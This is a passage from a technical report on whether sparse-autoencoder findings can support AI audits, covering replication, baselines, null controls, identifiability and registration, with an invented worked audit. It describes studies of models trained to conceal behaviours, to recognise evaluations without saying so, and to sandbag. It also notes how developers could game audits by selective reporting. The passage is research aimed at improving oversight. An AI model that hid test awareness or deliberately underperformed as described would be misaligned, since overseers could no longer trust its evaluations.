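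$$\sqrt{\frac{0.026^2 + 0.014^2}{3}} \approx 0.017,$$

and with so few runs the 95% margin is about 0.054. The true gap could lie anywhere from −0.025 to 0.083. For editing, the margin is about 0.10.

Three runs therefore can't establish either that the trained SAE is better on this probing test or that the two are equally good. Developers could exploit the same ambiguity in an audit by running a small comparison with a probe, finding no significant difference and reporting that the SAE "matches" the probe. Claiming that the SAE is better requires an interval for its advantage that lies entirely above zero, and claiming that it is as good requires one that excludes any shortfall larger than a limit the developer set in advance.

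The same check applies to favourable results. Gerasimov and colleagues report that their pooled GPT-2 dictionary raised the score for probing with one latent from 0.656 to 0.673 and the label score from 0.818 to 0.850. Chanin's noise measurements on another GPT-2 dictionary imply thresholds of about 0.024 for probing and 0.012 for labels. Only the label improvement exceeds its threshold, although a different labelling model could change the noise.

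### Two scores to drop

Chanin advises researchers to stop using two SAEBench scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as between a profession and a gender. It removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

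Both TPP and SCR can get worse as an SAE trains. When the test removed 50 or more latents, TPP fell during training for every SAE Chanin tried. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its standard setting of ten latents. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how well the dictionaries had recovered the true directions (rank correlation −0.03).

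Yet both scores fell to almost zero when Chanin shuffled or randomized the dictionary, as a good score should. A score can therefore pass these null controls and still rank working dictionaries badly.

The remaining scores are also poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven distinguished the variants clearly better than chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were causal editing and probing on the 113 datasets with one latent and with five. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. These results come from one language model, and the runs were short enough that training may not have finished. Still, a high benchmark score is poor evidence for an audit finding, because the score describes a whole dictionary and the finding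 depends on a few latents.

### Naming the comparison in advance

A standard could require the developer to write down the baseline, the null control, and the smallest difference that will count, in the units of the claim, before running the analysis. The baseline should be the simplest method that could support the same claim, with the same examples and as much tuning as the SAE received. The null control must go through every step of the analysis, including any search for promising latents.

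Suppose a developer claims that a latent detects when a model recognises a test. The baseline is logistic regression on the same activations, and the null control is the best latent that the same search finds on an untrained copy. The developer trains five dictionaries on each model, finds the matching latent each time and also retrains the probe five times, always with new training examples. If the standard deviation is 0.010 in each case, the formula for five runs gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.015. These accuracies are invented:

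| Method | Average accuracy on new transcripts |
|---|---|
| Latent from the trained model | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on the activations | 0.86 |
| Best latent from the untrained copy | 0.79 |

The latent scores 0.05 above the null control, so the result reflects more than the wording of the transcripts. It scores 0.02 below the probe, and that difference is also reliable. The developer should use the probe to report how often the model recognises a test, and can credit the SAE with suggesting the concept.

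A finding can be true even if it performs worse than a baseline, because a latent can track a concept less accurately than a probe does. Failing to beat the null control is more serious, since it means the same analysis would have produced a similar result from a model that had learned nothing. A standard could allow the developer to keep a finding that performs worse than a baseline if the report includes the baseline's result. A finding that doesn't beat its null control shouldn't count as evidence about the model.

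## What replication can show without known true features

A latent can reappear in every retrained dictionary and still match nothing in the audited model, because retraining compares SAEs only with one another. An artefact, in what follows, is a latent that SAE training produces although the model has no corresponding feature. Whether a latent reappears and whether it is an artefact are separate questions, which gives four cases:

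| | Captures a model feature | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Reappears in most retrainings | A common feature with a direction of its own | Two correlated features that every run merges because the L0 is too low |
| Seldom reappears | One of several properties that share a plane with no preferred axes | A latent that fits an accident of one run's starting weights and text |

Retraining shows which row a latent belongs to, but the truth of a finding depends on the column.

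This example shows why more retraining can't separate the two cases in the top row. Suppose that in the SAE's training text, every test is a contrived story and every contrived story is a test. Model 1 has two features at right angles, $g_1$ for "this is a test" and $g_2$ for "this is contrived", and both have strength 1 on these stories. Model 2 has one feature, with direction $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ and strength $\sqrt2$. Both models produce the vector $g_1+g_2$ on every such story, so their activations are identical.

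Any SAE recipe will therefore produce the same results on both models, whatever the seed. A latent along $g_1+g_2$ will reappear equally often in both, although it captures a feature of model 2 and only a mixture of features in model 1. New text, unlike new seeds, could help distinguish the models, because model 1 would produce $g_2$ by itself on a contrived story that isn't a test.

Chanin also makes this point about benchmark scores, noting that an arbitrary function of the latents would pass a repeatability test if it always gave the same answer.

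### How much one replication is worth

Replication can still change how likely a finding is to be true. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{reappears})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{reappears})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{reappears}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{reappears}\mid\text{artefact})} .$$

Suppose that latents for real features reappear in 90% of retrained dictionaries and artefacts in 30%. The rates in this example are invented. One replication then triples the odds that a latent represents a real feature, taking an auditor from 50% to 75% confidence. If all runs share a bias, such as too low an L0, that makes artefacts reappear 80% of the time, one replication multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the auditor's confidence rises from 50% to 53%.

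A mixture of the two is more realistic. In the last row of this table, one artefact in ten comes from the recipe and reappears as often as a real feature, while the other nine reappear 30% of the time:

| How often artefacts reappear | Factor after one replication | Probability | Factor after five out of five | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 243 | 99.6% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 1.8 | 64% |
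| 90% for one in ten, 30% for the rest | 2.5 | 71% | 9.6 | 91% |

In the mixed case the factor cannot exceed 10, however many dictionaries the developer trains, because the artefacts that come from the recipe recur in every one. An auditor who started at 10% could reach at most 53%. Changing the L0, the text or the method raises this limit if it removes some of those artefacts.

A failed replication is just as hard to interpret. With the first pair of rates, one failure lowers the probability that the finding is real from 50% to about 13%. But Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in which true features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If real features of the kind in question reappear 25% of the time and artefacts 30%, a failure is very slight evidence that the finding is real.

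The calculation therefore depends on two rates that nobody can measure directly on a deployed model. Theory gives some indication of when a shared bias is possible, and researchers can estimate the rates using tests with known answers.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Long before SAEs, mathematicians asked when a set of sparse sums can be decomposed in only one way. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) defines a sparse coding as unique if any other coding of the same data with at most $k$ active directions per data point differs only in the order and scale of the directions.

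Even with a known dictionary, an activation may have several sparse codes. For example, suppose four latents in a plane have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The activation $(1.4,\,1.4)$ is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes use two latents and leave no error, so reconstruction error is no basis for preferring either.

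This cannot happen if $k$, the number of active latents, is less than half the spark, which is the smallest number of latents whose directions are linearly dependent. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites this condition. If two different codes with $k$ active latents each gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most $2k$ directions is dependent, but $2k$ is less than the spark. In the plane above, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only codes with a single active latent are guaranteed to be unique. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, which would allow 384 active latents, but a few latents with directions in the same plane are enough to lower it to 3.

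The spark rules out only exact ties, and real SAEs leave some error. The restricted isometry property also covers near ties. It requires, for every code $z$ with few active latents,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

In plain words, any few latents must be nearly perpendicular, so that the length of their sum is close to what Pythagoras's theorem would give. Suppose the property holds for codes with $2k$ active latents and $\delta$ is below 1. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ with $k$ latents each reconstruct the same activation to within $\epsilon$, then $D(z-z')$ is at most $2\epsilon$ long, and

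$$\lVert z-z'\rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

With no error the codes are identical. With $\delta = 0.75$, they can differ by up to four times the error.

Learning the dictionary as well takes far more data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that a dictionary of $m$ directions is recoverable, up to an error proportional to the noise, from

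$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

samples. For four directions with two active, $N$ is 28. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, it is a number with 187 digits. This many samples are sufficient, not necessary, and fewer may do in practice. But the theorem gives no assurance for any dictionary that a developer could train. For dictionaries no wider than the activation vector, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves a much smaller bound, of order $r^3/(r-k)^2$ for $r$ directions, and leaves wider ones to later work. SAEs are almost always wider.

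Such results also tend to assume that every sample is an exact sum of a few directions, which *Dictionary Identification* (2009) calls unrealistic. Even if only one dictionary fits best, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries trained from different seeds to the loss function, which isn't convex and has many local optima.

### What an identifiable SAE changes

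Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and almost the same activations, apart from order and sign. Matching directions do not guarantee matching activations. Using a plane like the one above, they prove that two encoders can share one dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents. A developer could find a latent's direction in every retrained dictionary and still get different answers from each SAE about whether the latent was active on a given transcript.

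They name three obstacles in ordinary SAEs and change one thing for each:

- TopK and ReLU allow only non-negative activations, so a dictionary may spend two latents on a direction and its opposite. The new version keeps the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, whatever their sign.
- Latents that fire together may point in similar directions. Checking the restricted isometry property for every combination is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data actually produce, and add a penalty that pushes those latents apart.
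- An encoder with one linear step may be too simple to find the best code. The new encoder takes five steps and feeds each result into the next.

They then trained each version from several seeds, with 4,096 latents and 40 active. In this table, "directions" is the average absolute cosine between matched latents and "active sets" is the overlap in which latents fire, where 1 means complete agreement:

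| Version | Synthetic data: directions | Synthetic data: active sets | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed, with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed, with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia-160M, the same version is the least repeatable of the four, although it reconstructs best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The synthetic data also suited signed activations because they contained 4,096 concepts, each with positive and negative strengths. An SAE with non-negative activations would have needed 8,192 latents to represent them all.

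A second theorem guarantees near-identifiability when reconstruction error is low on almost every input, the modified isometry condition holds, and the latents fire in varied enough combinations. No two latents may always fire together, which excludes the case where tests are always contrived. The guarantee becomes exact only as the error goes to zero, and on Pythia-160M the squared error was between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations of length 1. When Nelson and colleagues later checked their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, they found one assumption about variety too weak and replaced it.

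Meeting the isometry condition is not, by itself, evidence about the audited model. Nelson and colleagues' penalty sums the squared cosines between each latent and the others in a group of 80. For random directions in 768 dimensions, this sum averages $79/768$, or about 0.10. The ordinary dictionary on Pythia-160M scored 0.183 and the one trained with the penalty scored 0.114, so a dictionary of random directions would score lower, and so better, than both. Only the requirement for low reconstruction error ties the dictionary to the data. Nelson and colleagues therefore don't claim that their SAE recovers the true features, or that its stability extends to data unlike its training data.

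### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

All of this theory assumes that each concept is one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives evidence that some concepts are not. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. Moving an activation from the "Wednesday" cluster towards the "Thursday" cluster changes the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour.

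An SAE can cover such a shape with a small fixed group of latents that spans the whole space containing it, or with many latents that each respond to one stretch of it. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs did something in between. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions, and the latents' ranges overlapped. In the shape for calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade.

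A loop has no natural boundaries between latents, so different seeds can divide it differently. Suppose the loop is a circle and the latents are evenly spaced. Three latents 120 degrees apart can represent every point on it with non-negative activations. If another run learns the same three rotated by 60 degrees, the best cosine is 0.5 and no latent has a match. With twelve latents, the nearest counterpart is never more than 15 degrees away, which gives a cosine of at least about 0.97, so every latent has a match whatever the rotation. The model represents the same circle in both cases, so whether the latents look stable depends only on how many of them the dictionary uses for it. Even a perfect replication rate wouldn't show that any of those twelve directions has a special role in the model.

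Decoder cosines are a poor guide to which latents belong to the same shape. On three known shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, grouping latents by decoder cosine failed to put the right ones together, while grouping them by how often they fire together worked well. The paper still describes grouping by co-firing as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. Its test on artificial shapes is also easier than an audit, because nobody knows the right number of active latents for a deployed model. The test mixed 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, and a small group of latents captured a shape best when about four latents were active, close to the right number for that data.

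Most of the shapes found so far represent concepts such as dates, temperature and colour, but one represents political bias and another represents uncertainty in scientific measurements. Audit concepts such as deception may therefore not be single directions either.

### Tests with a known answer

Synthetic data let researchers compare latents with true features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct width and L0. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents per batch of tokens, not per token) recovered 7–9%.

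Differences in how often features occur help reconcile the two figures. Frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences. An SAE that learns those and little else can explain most of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features. The missing features are the rare ones, which matters because audits are often about something rare.

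Unequal frequency only partly explains why training misses features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, with an explained variance of about 0.67. A complete and correct dictionary existed, and whether training found it depended on the activation rule.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a language model. The data have 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the 64 active latents in 768 dimensions of Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries. Random directions also lack the correlations and hierarchies of real concepts. The result that does carry over is that a dictionary can reach a respectable explained variance while finding almost none of the features.

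Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many of the features are arranged in trees, where a specific feature can occur only with its general parent. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They scored each latent as a detector of the closest true feature. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974.

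For most designs, the F1 barely changed across five seeds. That is good precision in ISO's sense, but it didn't bring the score closer to 1. Reconstruction was misleading here too. Matching Pursuit, a design that picks its latents one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance and matched the true features even less well.

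They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, so a design that fails when every concept really is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the synthetic data could be harder than real data in some other way. They estimate that their directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the true number of features is unknown. Success on the benchmark is even less likely to carry over to a real model, which may contain structure that nobody thought to simulate.

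The benchmark could also supply the two rates that the Bayesian calculation needs. A researcher would retrain the same SAE several times, separate the latents that match a true direction from those that don't, and count how often each kind reappears. These rates would apply only to that training recipe and data, but they would be better than a guess.

In an extra analysis of their shared-plane data, Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the true features that seldom reappeared. They collected examples on which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the part that the stable latents explained, and clustered what remained. The data were very simple, with every active feature at the same strength, so the method may not work on a real model.

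Developers can also train a known objective into a language model, as Anthropic did with the hidden objective whose central idea SAEs missed. This is the closest of these tests to a real audit, because the activations come from a trained language model. But the developers know only what they trained the model to do, not which directions it uses to do it, so they can score claims that the objective is present but not the latents themselves. A planted objective may also be easier to detect than one that emerges unintentionally, in which case the test would overestimate the success rate in real audits.

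If a developer ran the same audit on many models with planted objectives and on unaltered copies, it would learn how often the audit finds a real objective and how often it reports one that isn't there. Those rates would cover the whole audit, including how latents are chosen and labelled, which tests on synthetic vectors can't measure.

### What a latent is supposed to be

Researchers disagree about whether true features are the right standard. Paulo and Belrose conclude from their seed experiments that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. They describe feature discovery as dividing the activation space into categories, which can be divided further. Dictionaries overlapped less as they grew wider, as one would expect if there were many acceptable ways to divide the space.

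One would also expect seeds to disagree if a single correct list existed and training failed to find it, as happened to three of four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' simplest setting. Disagreement therefore doesn't settle whether a true list exists, but it does mean that a developer can't present one dictionary as that list.

Song and colleagues take a more demanding view and want consistency across runs to be a primary goal of SAE research. Nelson and colleagues partly agree. They call identifiability a bare minimum for some uses, because two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* disputes this inference, because two runs can divide the same curve in different but equally valid ways.

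The stability an audit should require depends on the claim. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different latents and still capture the same information. Neither shows that its individual latents exist as separate units in the model. If a finding names a single latent, the developer should have to show that other training runs produce the same one. That test is too strict for a finding about a group of latents.

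A third view is that finding the true units matters less than correctly predicting what the model will do. This is an advantage for an audit because anyone with access can check a prediction by running the model, whereas there are no known true features to check latents against. On this view, a developer could use an unstable or mixed latent as long as predictions based on it were correct.

A prediction can hold on the audit's prompts for the wrong reason. A latent that merges "test" with "contrived" predicts perfectly while the two coincide but fails once ordinary users send contrived requests. Auditors look inside a model largely because they can't try every situation that will arise after release. The most informative predictions are therefore about inputs for which two readings of a latent imply different results. For this latent, those would be contrived requests from real users and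 tests that look like ordinary work.

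## Matching the requirements to the kind of claim

A test that can invalidate one kind of claim may be irrelevant to another, so running every test on every finding would waste much of the effort. This table grades seven requirements for each kind of claim. "Essential" means that the claim shouldn't count as evidence without the test.

| Demand | Presence: the model represents X | Activity: X was active on these inputs | Causal: X drives this behaviour | Absence: the model has no X |
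|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Essential: the latent may be an accident of one run | Essential: counterparts must fire on the same inputs | Useful: the intervention changed the real model whatever other runs learn, but repeating it guards against a fluke | Beside the point: there is no latent to match |
| Other widths and L0 values | Essential: a low L0 can merge X with a correlated feature | Essential: a narrower latent may fire in place of this one | Useful: a mixed latent moves more than X | Essential: X may appear only in another dictionary |
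| Second method and second label | Essential: replication can't show that the label is right | Essential: near misses show what else activates the latent | Essential for the name X, beside the point for the bare effect | Essential: one credible positive result blocks the claim |
| Reconstruction error | Beside the point: a poor dictionary can contain a sound latent | Useful: high error on these inputs warns of missed cases | Essential for ablation: the error may compensate for the latent | Essential: X may lie in the error |
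| Baseline | Useful: a probe may support the claim more simply | Essential: a probe may count X with fewer mistakes | Useful: a direction computed without an SAE may have the same effect | Useful: the best simple detector belongs in the search |
| Null control | Essential: an untrained copy may yield an equally good latent | Essential: the wording alone may activate the latent | Essential: random latents may have the same effect | Beside the point: it exposes false alarms, and the danger here is a miss |
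| Known or planted cases | Useful: they show that the method can find such a concept | Essential: they give the miss rate | Beside the point: the developer observes the effect directly | Essential: silence means nothing if the method can't detect X |

For a causal claim, the developer needs matching effects more than matching directions. In Li's three vision settings, only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents had partners that reproduced their ablation in all four other dictionaries. Conversely, effects may be more reproducible than directions. In networks trained to solve physical equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched directions from different SAE seeds. Yet the parts of the network identified as causally important stayed stable when the team retrained the network. This is only a hint, because the team varied the SAE in one comparison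 and the network in the other.

### Detection power for absence claims

Detection power is the share $r$ of true cases that a method catches. Suppose X is present in a share $q$ of transcripts and the method gives no false alarms. The chance that it stays silent on all of $N$ independent transcripts is $(1-qr)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that silence leaves open:

$$q_{\max} = \frac{1-0.05^{1/N}}{r} .$$

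If a method that catches 90% of cases finds no X in 50 transcripts, X could still be present in up to about 6% of them. If the method catches 31%, the limit rises to 19%. If it catches 5%, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the result doesn't rule out any frequency of X.

To measure $r$, the developer needs models in which the answer is known. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours and not to disclose it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that only send prompts to the model, although tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that did well on their own failed to improve the investigator's results, so a standard should measure detection power for the whole audit procedure.

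Awareness of being tested is harder to train into a model, because it varies from prompt to prompt. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to keep that recognition out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each prompt. The team tried ten linear probes and two newer families of methods on the model's activations, and none recovered the label reliably.

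The experiments did not include SAEs, so the result doesn't show that an SAE would fail. But a developer can't assume that a method that detects awareness the model writes down will also detect unspoken awareness. The label also has limits. When the model's instructions identified it as one of the models that use the sign, it produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Good results on this model might not carry over to tests that look less like exams.

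### Three forms of clause

A standard can express any of these demands in three ways. For retraining with new seeds, a disclosure clause would require the developer to report how many dictionaries it retrained and how many contained a match. A procedural clause would also fix the number of retrainings, the matching rule and the test texts. A threshold clause would add a pass mark, such as a match in 95% of the retrained dictionaries.

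Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't go out of date, but it lets every developer choose a different method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare. Auditors who received only disclosures would often face the same problem.

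A threshold makes enforcement easier, but developers can train towards it, and a threshold for explained variance or stability would favour particular types of SAE. Reporting only a pass or fail also leaves out how close the result was. A developer with nine matches in ten retrainings has a lower bound of 0.61 on the reappearance probability, which falls well short of a 95% rule but may be enough for a modest claim.

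A fixed procedure without a pass mark therefore suits most of the requirements. The null control is an exception because its pass mark isn't arbitrary. The finding has to beat the result from an untrained model, though the standard would still have to specify by how much.

### Where the thresholds come from

Three numbers from the literature are the likeliest candidates for pass marks, and the evidence behind them differs.

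The decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 began as an exploratory choice, but researchers have since tested it. Leask and colleagues, who used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, checked how well the cosine predicts whether adding a latent to a narrower dictionary reduces that dictionary's error. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary to destroy any real correspondence with the other, no latent reached 0.7. Li's data, from vision models, come closest to testing the threshold for an audit. In the three main settings, every pair that passed the output test had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, and 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 passed. For those models, the threshold is therefore useful for ruling out matches but unreliable for confirming them.

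Li chose the output error cutoff of 0.25 by judgment. Nobody has shown that an auditor who accepts pairs at 0.25 reaches correct conclusions more often than one who requires 0.1.

The 95% reappearance cutoff is also a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the latents above it with those that almost never reappear. That comparison leaves out the latents in between, so it doesn't test the cutoff. Their main trends held under reasonable changes to the cutoff, but which latents fall in each group depends on it. A standard that adopted 95% would need separate evidence that findings above it are true more often than findings at, say, 80%.

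### Selective reporting

Even a well-chosen rule fails if the developer can choose what to report. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has a 3% chance of returning in every one of five retrainings. But a developer who trains ten dictionaries and reports only five that contain a match will succeed 62% of the time. The developer can get a similar advantage by trying several matching rules, or by retraining until the count looks good.

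Choosing latents after seeing the results is a larger problem, because a dictionary contains so many. If a test has a 1% false-positive rate, a search through 16,384 irrelevant latents will produce about 164 apparent discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs, which builds a decoy for each latent. The decoy has the same statistical relationships with the other latents but carries no extra information about the outcome, such as whether a transcript was a test. The analyst can limit the expected share of false discoveries by selecting only latents that predict the outcome better than their decoys by a large enough margin. This method doesn't test whether a latent's label is right.

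Registration limits these choices by making the developer write them down first. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, disclose pilot runs, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Registration of an SAE audit would also specify the latent or group, its label, the matching rule, the number of seeds and the criterion for each test. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise require the analyst to choose the sets of latents beforehand or on separate data. Their intervals also widen with the number of results, using a multiplier of 1.96 for one result and 2.81 for ten.

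Registered studies of neural networks already exist, and their unfavourable results are visible:

- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of a geometric property of Gemma's activations, fixed its decision rule in advance and found the opposite of what it had predicted.
- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass.
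- Of the three comparisons that Li planned, only the one between matched pairs and controls succeeded in every setting. The output test agreed with itself by the required margin over the cosine rule in only one setting, by a single pair in 2,560, and in none on new images. The third comparison, about whether latents keep their names, gave no answer.

A developer can still run the whole analysis in private and register it afterwards. The auditor can make this much harder by choosing the random seeds after registration and withholding the test transcripts until the analysis is final. Each set of transcripts can be used this way only once, so the auditor needs spare sets in case the first results suggest a new hypothesis. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for a registration mandate in AI research, cites a survey in which researchers recommended registration overall but said that it can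 increase stress and lengthen projects.

### A worked audit file

All the numbers in this file are invented. A developer trains a dictionary on an 8-billion-parameter model and finds latent 4071, which it labels "recognises a test". It registers the analysis, then trains fifteen more dictionaries: ten with new seeds, four with other widths and L0 values, and one on an untrained copy of the model. The auditor has written 800 new transcripts, and releases 400 for the main tests while keeping 400 in reserve. The latent fires on this share of the first 400, with 100 transcripts in each cell:

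| | Contrived prompt | Ordinary-looking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 92% | 31% |
| Real request | 64% | 4% |

| Test | Registered criterion | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Report matches at a layer error of 0.25, and at 0.1 and 0.5 | 9 of 10; 6 at the stricter bound and 10 at the looser | Reported, with a lower bound of 0.61 |
| Widths and L0 | A group of at most four latents, with a group error of at most 0.25 on separate texts, in all four dictionaries | Errors from 0.08 to 0.21; two latents needed at double the L0 | Pass for a group |
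| Second label | An independent labeller agrees with "recognises a test" | The labeller writes "contrived scenario" | Fail |
| Reconstruction error | Removing it lowers the rate of remarks about tests by less than 15 points, with 95% confidence | 70% falls to 65.5% on 200 tests; margin of 9 points | Pass |
| Baseline | Report a probe's accuracy at telling tests from real requests | Probe 74%, latent 64% | Probe is better |
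| Null control | Beat the best latent from the untrained copy by more than 5 points, with 95% confidence | 64% against 58%; margin of 7 points | Fail |
| Steering, remarks | Subtracting the latent reduces remarks about tests more than any of 19 random latents | 70% falls to 38%; largest random fall is 9 points | Pass |
| Steering, conduct | Subtracting the latent increases misconduct | None of 200 rises to 3 of 200 | Fail |

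The latent replicates well but has the wrong label. When it fires, the prompt is a test 64% of the time and contrived 80% of the time. The L0 result fits this reading, since two latents replace it at double the L0, one that fires on contrived prompts in general and one that fires on mentions of grading.

But "contrived scenario" is a new hypothesis, and the developer can't confirm it on the transcripts that suggested it. The developer registers an amendment, repeats the search on the untrained copy for the new concept, and opens the reserved transcripts. On these, the latent identifies contrived prompts with 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for the best latent from the untrained copy. The 13-point difference exceeds the required margin of 6 points, so the new label passes. A new probe reaches 86%.

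The steering result also needs replication. When the developer steers with the counterparts from the nine matching dictionaries, remarks about tests fall to between 35% and 47%, a much larger drop than any random latent causes. The increase in misconduct is too small to interpret, because all three cases would fall in the steered half by chance about 12% of the time.

The auditor may then write:

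- **Presence:** "The model's activations contain a reproducible signal that a prompt looks contrived. A matching latent appeared in 9 of 10 retrained dictionaries, which supports a reappearance probability of at least 0.61." The auditor may not write that this latent represents awareness of being tested.
- **Activity:** "The latent identified contrived prompts with 78% accuracy and a probe with 86%." Any count of contrived prompts should come from the probe.
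- **Causal:** "Subtracting this signal reduced the model's remarks about being tested from 70% to 38%." The auditor may not write that the model behaves well because it recognises tests.

The developer also wanted to report that the model hadn't recognised 50 long coding transcripts as tests, because the latent never fired on them. The auditor has to reject this claim because the latent fired on only 31% of ordinary-looking tests. Even if its detection power were 31%, the model could have recognised up to 19% of the 50. The true detection power is unknown, since nobody knows which of the ordinary-looking tests the model recognised.

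### What the retrainings cost

Korznikov and colleagues report 12 A100 hours per SAE, for 500 million tokens and models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the fifteen retrainings in the worked file would take about 180 hours on one A100, or a week and a half with some time for failed runs. Labelling, steering and the output tests would add to this.

Producing an SAE for a frontier model takes more computation than for a smaller model because both parts of the work grow. The developer has to run the audited model on all the SAE's training text, which takes computation roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses per token. Training the SAE takes computation in proportion to the length of the activation vector times the number of latents. For Korznikov and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, that product is $2{,}304 \times 73{,}728$, or about 170 million. For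 a frontier model, assuming a vector of 16,384 entries and about a million latents, it is about 17 billion, a hundred times as large.

If both parts grew a hundredfold, fifteen retrainings would take about 18,000 A100 hours, and training on ten times as much text would raise that to 180,000. The SAE would have about 34 billion weights, so it wouldn't fit on one processor during training. These are rough estimates, since developers don't publish the dimensions of their largest models.

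Developers can avoid some of this work by running the model once, storing the activations and letting each SAE draw its own sample from them. At two bytes per number, 500 million of these longer vectors take up about 16 terabytes. Sharing one pool of text would make the retrainings less independent, so the pool should be much larger than any single sample.

Training on less text is a riskier way to save. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, one Gemma-2-2B dictionary trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.797 on probing with one latent, only slightly below the 0.805 for a dictionary trained on 500 million. But Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the latents they could label were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A developer who cut the training text could get nearly the same benchmark score but find that fewer of the latents replicate.

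Time also matters, because a developer may want to audit several versions of a model before release. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the team looking for deliberately underperforming models did not use SAEs because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. A later analysis used an existing public SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two models fine-tuned from that model. Reusing an SAE avoids training a new one for each version, but the developer still has to measure its reconstruction error on each.

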